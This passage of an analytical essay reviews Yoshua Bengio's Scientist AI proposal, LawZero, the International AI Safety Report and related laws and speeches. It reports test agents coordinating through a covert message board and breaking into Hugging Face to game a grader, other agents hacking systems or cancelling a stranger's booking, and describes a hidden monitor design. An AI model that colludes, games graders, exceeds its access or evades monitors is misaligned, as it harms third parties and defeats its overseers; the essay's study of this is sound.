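Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards danger, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, where the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 crucial moments for each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

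The paper presents the figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it assumes independence. A network that misunderstands one thing about vulnerable people could misjudge all 10,000 moments for the same reason, and the share would then be close to 1%. The paper suggests searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

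Other safety researchers have long worried that training might produce a hidden planner inside a network even though nobody rewarded one. Such a planner could answer honestly until lying about risk served its purpose. Bengio and colleagues reply that either its plans would appear in the written explanations the system uses to reach its answers, or it would have to lie consistently about harm. They argue that lying would worsen its score, because training must give real weight to questions about harm, and that few Predictors with a given score would lie in just the right pattern. They concede that the explanations might not reveal reasoning the network never puts into words. The argument about lying depends on R being small, so the reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

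The guarantee also does not cover misuse, agents that developers build around the Predictor, or dangers that the data do not reveal. It does not establish that many individually acceptable answers are acceptable together, which was the problem in the gambling game. The paper assumes that they are for a perfect Predictor and says that developers would have to check this for each use.

The paper contains no experiment. It describes what the program that turns text into attributed claims must do, but doesn't supply that program. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, except in comparison experiments, so a Scientist AI would have to be trained from scratch, which takes a great deal of computing power. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, roughly seven times its founding donations. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s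 LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026), the money will pay for a computing partnership in Canada and an office in Berlin. This is a large and risky investment by the two governments, because the design's main safety claim depends on two numbers that have not been measured. It may still be reasonable, since building the system is probably the only way to learn whether it works.

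Even if Scientist AI worked perfectly, people could still lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-authored, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI system deceives anyone. An honest predictor might speed this up by making AI easier to trust with the work.

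### How far Mila itself turned

Krueger's appointment is relevant to Mila's turn toward safety research, but Mila already had about 100 professors in 2022, so one more can't have changed the balance of the faculty much.

The affiliations listed on the two papers indicate that the work moved from Mila to LawZero. The 2024 paper has seven authors, four of whom list Mila. The 2026 paper has 16 authors, ten of whom list LawZero, including the only three who list Mila. Two papers are a small sample, and Bengio is an author of both, but the shift is consistent with the changes in leadership. Bengio stopped leading Mila three months before he founded LawZero as a separate organisation for the research he now cared about most.

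Mila's AI Safety Studio, which opened in October 2025, began with young people's use of chatbots, and in July 2026 it presented a guardrail for suicide prevention. Its general method resembles LawZero's, since both put a separate check on what a model produces. But the Studio works on harm that chatbots can do today, which is closer to what Melanie Mitchell asked for in the Munk Debate than to Bengio's warnings about extinction. Research on loss of control took place mainly at LawZero, while Mila added safety to its existing work.

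### The appeal to leave the companies

LawZero also needs staff, and many of the best-qualified people work for the companies Bengio criticises. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must win the race against China, and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubted that regulation would come in time.

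Bengio was milder in his 2024 interview with TIME, although he already thought that safety work was lagging at the leading companies. By 2026, after AI agents had acted against explicit instructions, the main change was in his view of what the companies' employees should do about it.

Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also had an interest in the outcome, because in the letter he presents LawZero as an alternative that lacks "time, and people like you". That interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is relevant to anyone deciding whether to resign.

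Staff had begun leaving Anthropic before Bengio wrote his letter. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jacob Coxon, whom Bengio quotes in the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September.

The wider argument about quitting continued after the letter. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposed the view that safety-minded employees and companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). He too would prefer a global pause, but if none comes, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to be ahead, so that they can stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research with the most advanced models. On this view, resignations weaken the fallback plan and add little to the chance of a pause.

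Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that public resignations work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback plan amounts in practice to what openly domineering technologists want, since in both cases people who believe they are the good ones accelerate to arrive first.

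Alexander's plan works only if a company stops when it is ahead, even with competitors close behind and investors waiting. In his letter, Bengio gives reasons to doubt that one would. Under his alternative, researchers who move to LawZero can continue working on safety, but they lose access to the frontier companies' unreleased models, and LawZero has not yet shown that its own design works.

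## How his framings entered reports, laws and statements, 2024 to 2026

Bengio has reached most governments through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. Countries at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support such a review. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which introduced him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The review would summarise existing research and recommend no policies. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the review.

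An interim edition appeared in May 2024. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one member of its advisory panel. For the second edition, published in February 2026, a team of more than 30 wrote the drafts and outside specialists read early versions. Senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the panel then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided what to change. Governments therefore cannot remove a passage, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line. This gives the writers speed and independence, but no government has endorsed their findings. The United States had a nominee on the first panel but is not listed on the second.

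The writers finished the first edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, before it was published, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a chair's note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. Shorter updates followed in late 2025, starting in October.

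The report sorts risks by how harm comes about. Someone may use AI to do harm deliberately, AI may fail in ordinary use, or harm may come from many people and firms using AI at once.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Largely the same |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, bias, loss of control | Unreliable answers, loss of control |
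| Systemic risks | Job losses, a global research divide, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright infringement | Job losses, weaker human autonomy |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the list is shorter because the report covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI instead of duplicating it.

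The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, and one that waits for proof may act too late. The idea closely resembles a 1980 argument by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are visible, changing it has become difficult.

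The dilemma doesn't favour either acting early or waiting. To conclude that governments should act early, one must also assume that the possible harm is much worse than the wasted effort, or that it cannot be undone. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues slightly strengthened the case against haste by warning that early measures might be harmful or become entrenched. The first edition mentions partial solutions, such as safeguards that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

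### Loss of control

A law or policy paper may contain one of Bengio's framings because he helped write it, because its writers cited work he led, or because they reached the same idea another way. The EU's code of practice is the clearest example of a document he helped write. Companies that make the most advanced AI models can voluntarily follow it to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Three working groups wrote its chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Bengio as chair of one group and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, as one of his vice-chairs.

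According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Bengio helped write the code, but he probably wasn't the reason it included loss of control. His group worked on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald's worked on identifying risks. The AI Act already mentioned unintended problems of control when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim report. The governments at Bletchley had also listed "issues of control" in their joint declaration, the day before Britain announced that Bengio would chair the report.

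The idea is much older than these documents, as Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an influential account of how AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Russell had made the technical argument to Bengio's field years before Bengio accepted it. Bengio's contribution was to put the idea into a document for which 30 governments had nominated advisers, where it had to be stated more cautiously. The 2025 edition reports that some experts find loss of control within several years implausible while others find it likely, and that AI at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

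The code's chairs also did not have final control over its text. Members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed transparency measures and weakened risk assessment, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but warned that enforcing it would require far more staff. They had written it for 5 to 15 companies, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is covered, and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years.

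### From the evidence dilemma to a Californian law

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to advise California on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written under the scholars' direction, is the best-documented case of others using Bengio's work. Bommasani and colleagues write that they build "directly upon" the international report, and they adopt its three categories of risk and quote its statement of the evidence dilemma in full. Rishi Bommasani was also one of the international report's writers, and Bengio reviewed a draft of the Californian one.

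Bommasani and colleagues drew a different policy from the dilemma than Bengio does. In *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, his slides for a committee of the California Assembly, Bengio describes loss of control as having extreme severity and unknown likelihood. He draws an arrow from there to the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that California should produce the missing evidence. They favoured published safety practices, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. They also advised legislators to ask how much risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. People who think extinction is unlikely can accept all of this, which probably helps explain why the framing spread so widely.

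State senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, amended the bill to include the findings of the California report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

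The law counts a model that evades its developer's or user's control as a source of catastrophic risk if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This weakened the law as a way to escape the evidence dilemma, because a regulator would want evidence from near misses before a disaster.

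SB 53 is therefore connected to Bengio only indirectly, through a report that cited his. Even this overstates his influence on its wording about control, because SB 1047 already treated a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident. Wiener had introduced that bill in February 2024, before any edition of the international report. SB 53 includes transparency and whistleblower protection, which were both on Bengio's slides. It requires companies to disclose the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Bengio also wanted mandatory liability insurance, which the law doesn't include.

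### Precaution, concentration of power and safe design

A recital in the EU code applies the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. The wording closely matches Bengio's position, and he chaired one of the groups responsible for the text. But the EU put the principle into its treaties in 1992, for environmental policy, and European drafters would have known it without him.

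The concern about concentration of power has had less influence. The code mentions it only as an example of risks that companies should consider, outside the four they must assess. Here too, the idea is at least as likely to have come from another chair. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another of the three working groups, had published *The Tech Coup* in 2024, a book about the threat that technology companies' power poses to democracy. Bengio had also raised the concern before 2023. The international report treated it as market concentration, where the danger is that many hospitals or banks might depend on one faulty system. That is narrower than the danger of a company or government using AI to dominate others, and in 2026 the report no longer gave market concentration its own section.

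Safe design has hardly entered law. The code and SB 53 both call for companies to examine and manage whatever models they choose to build, and neither calls for a different kind of AI. Bommasani and colleagues recommend building safety into early design choices, but they draw this lesson from the history of the internet, where early technical decisions proved hard to reverse. Governments have supported Bengio's own version of safe design by funding LawZero, but they have not made rules that require it.

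The UN's AI panel resembles Bengio's report in form, but both follow the example of the IPCC, so the likeness is weak evidence that the UN borrowed from him. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended creating the panel in September 2024, four months after the report's interim edition came out. The clearest documented adjustment was to Bengio's report, when he and his colleagues narrowed the second edition partly to make room for the panel.

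### The agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, they belonged to a group of about 1,200 that had communicated through an improvised message board. Their main aim was to learn how the automated grader worked so they could make answers obtained by a forbidden shortcut look legitimate.

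Five months earlier, the second edition of the report had stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The attack weakens that reassurance without quite contradicting it, because the report uses the term only for cases with no clear way of regaining control, and people could still intervene. OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication between agents in May but had not understood its importance, and the tests continued until July.

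In September, Bengio suggested in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that such behaviour has the same two causes given in the Scientist AI paper: imitation of human writing and training by reward. He expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers train them differently. He presents these claims as hypotheses. The agents' interest in the grader fits the reward explanation well, but a single incident cannot show how much imitation contributed.

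Qinghua Lu, of Australia's national science agency, and Bengio proposed a layered design in which software called a harness controls an agent's tools, permissions and network access. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as installing a software patch, the Predictor from Scientist AI estimates whether the patch will work, interrupt a service or open a new weakness. Ordinary programs check that the agent has permission and the right target. The harness can then allow the action, restrict it, request another plan, refer it to a person or switch to something safer. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's activity through a one-way channel, so the agent cannot write to the monitor or learn from it that anyone is watching.

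Most of the evidence in the paper supports the conventional layers. In one case, an Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The booking system had not checked whose reservation it was cancelling. In three other incidents, agents that Anthropic was testing broke into real organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet, and the agents used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. Better passwords and permission checks would have prevented much of this without any Scientist AI. Lu and Bengio's argument for the Predictor is strongest for actions that are technically permitted but have bad consequences, and nobody has yet tested it on those.

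### At the Security Council

Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI posed three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). His list differs from the report's three categories. He treated loss of control as its own category, where the report counts it as one kind of malfunction. He also chose concentration of power from the many systemic risks, although the report's second edition had just dropped its section on market concentration. He was speaking as an advocate, and the list reflects his own priorities.

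Bengio asked that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release. He wanted them to be required to hold a licence, as makers of medicines and aircraft are, and to carry liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to guarantee AI that is safe by design. The most demanding of these proposals is proof before training, whereas SB 53 lets a company train first and publish its assessment later.

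Insurance would make companies pay in advance for the risks they take, because an insurer charges more for a system it considers dangerous and may refuse to cover one it cannot assess. This could work well for cyberattacks or banking failures, but it does little about extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. For the worst cases, Bengio's plan therefore depends on the licence.

Few of these demands were new. He had been calling for licences since at least the week he became the report's chair, according to The Logic's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*. The attack on Hugging Face had given him a new audience, but an international agreement still seemed distant. The United States can veto any binding resolution of the Council, and nine days before the speech, President Trump had called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing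 control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

In his October letter, Bengio wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Council that were "very similar to mine". The similarity is poor evidence that he persuaded them, because both had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and their companies' agents had caused the incidents everyone was discussing. Bengio doubted that they meant what they said, because their companies were still racing towards AI that improves itself.

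Two months later, both men published plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

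Amodei's plan is the closer of the two to Bengio's. Both would let outsiders examine a system and let a government stop its training. But if the government does nothing, a company could proceed under Amodei's plan, which gives the government a power to block, and could not under Bengio's, which requires a licence. This difference matters a great deal if regulators are short of staff, as the chairs of the EU code feared. Amodei also opposes a general pause but would accept a delay of fixed length, whereas Bengio would require proof of safety, however long that takes.

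Altman and Brockman's limits resemble the requirements recommended in the *Science* paper that Bengio wrote with Hinton, which would take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities. But the paper addressed governments, while the OpenAI plan begins with an agreement among companies. Bengio told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". By that standard, a few companies setting their own limits would be an example of concentrated power, even if the limits were good.

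### Criticism of the report and its chair

The most developed criticism of the report came within a week of its first full edition. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that the report concentrates on technical remedies and treats social factors as extras. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. It holds that safety depends on the whole arrangement of machines, users, managers and rules, so nobody can make a model safe by working on the model alone. Dobbe also objects that the report lists risks without explaining how its authors chose them or what they might have left out.

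The first edition was openly limited to technical methods, and Dobbe credits it with recognising the need for system safety. The second edition goes further towards answering him, with sections on institutional problems and on making society more resilient. It also explains its choice of risks and lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. Lu and Bengio also accept much of his main point in their layered design. But Dobbe had wanted attention to AI's environmental damage and to inequality, and the second edition dropped the environment from its list of risks.

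Bengio chairs a review that recommends no policies while campaigning for specific ones, so a government opposed to licensing might reasonably wonder whether the evidence was selected to support licensing. The report answers this concern formally with disclaimers. The first edition states that it does not represent the chair's views, and the second that it does not necessarily represent them, though both give him ultimate responsibility for the report. The writers share control of the content, and the senior advisers include not only Hinton and Russell but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting forecasts of imminent catastrophe.

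The report treats loss of control much more hesitantly than Bengio's speeches do, which is better evidence than its disclaimers that his colleagues restrained him, or that he restrained himself. People are more likely to confuse his views with the report's findings outside the report. His slides for the California Assembly identified him as its chair, and one of them contained both the evidence dilemma and a call for mandatory liability insurance. A legislator could easily have taken the call for insurance as a finding of the 96 experts, who had made no such recommendation.
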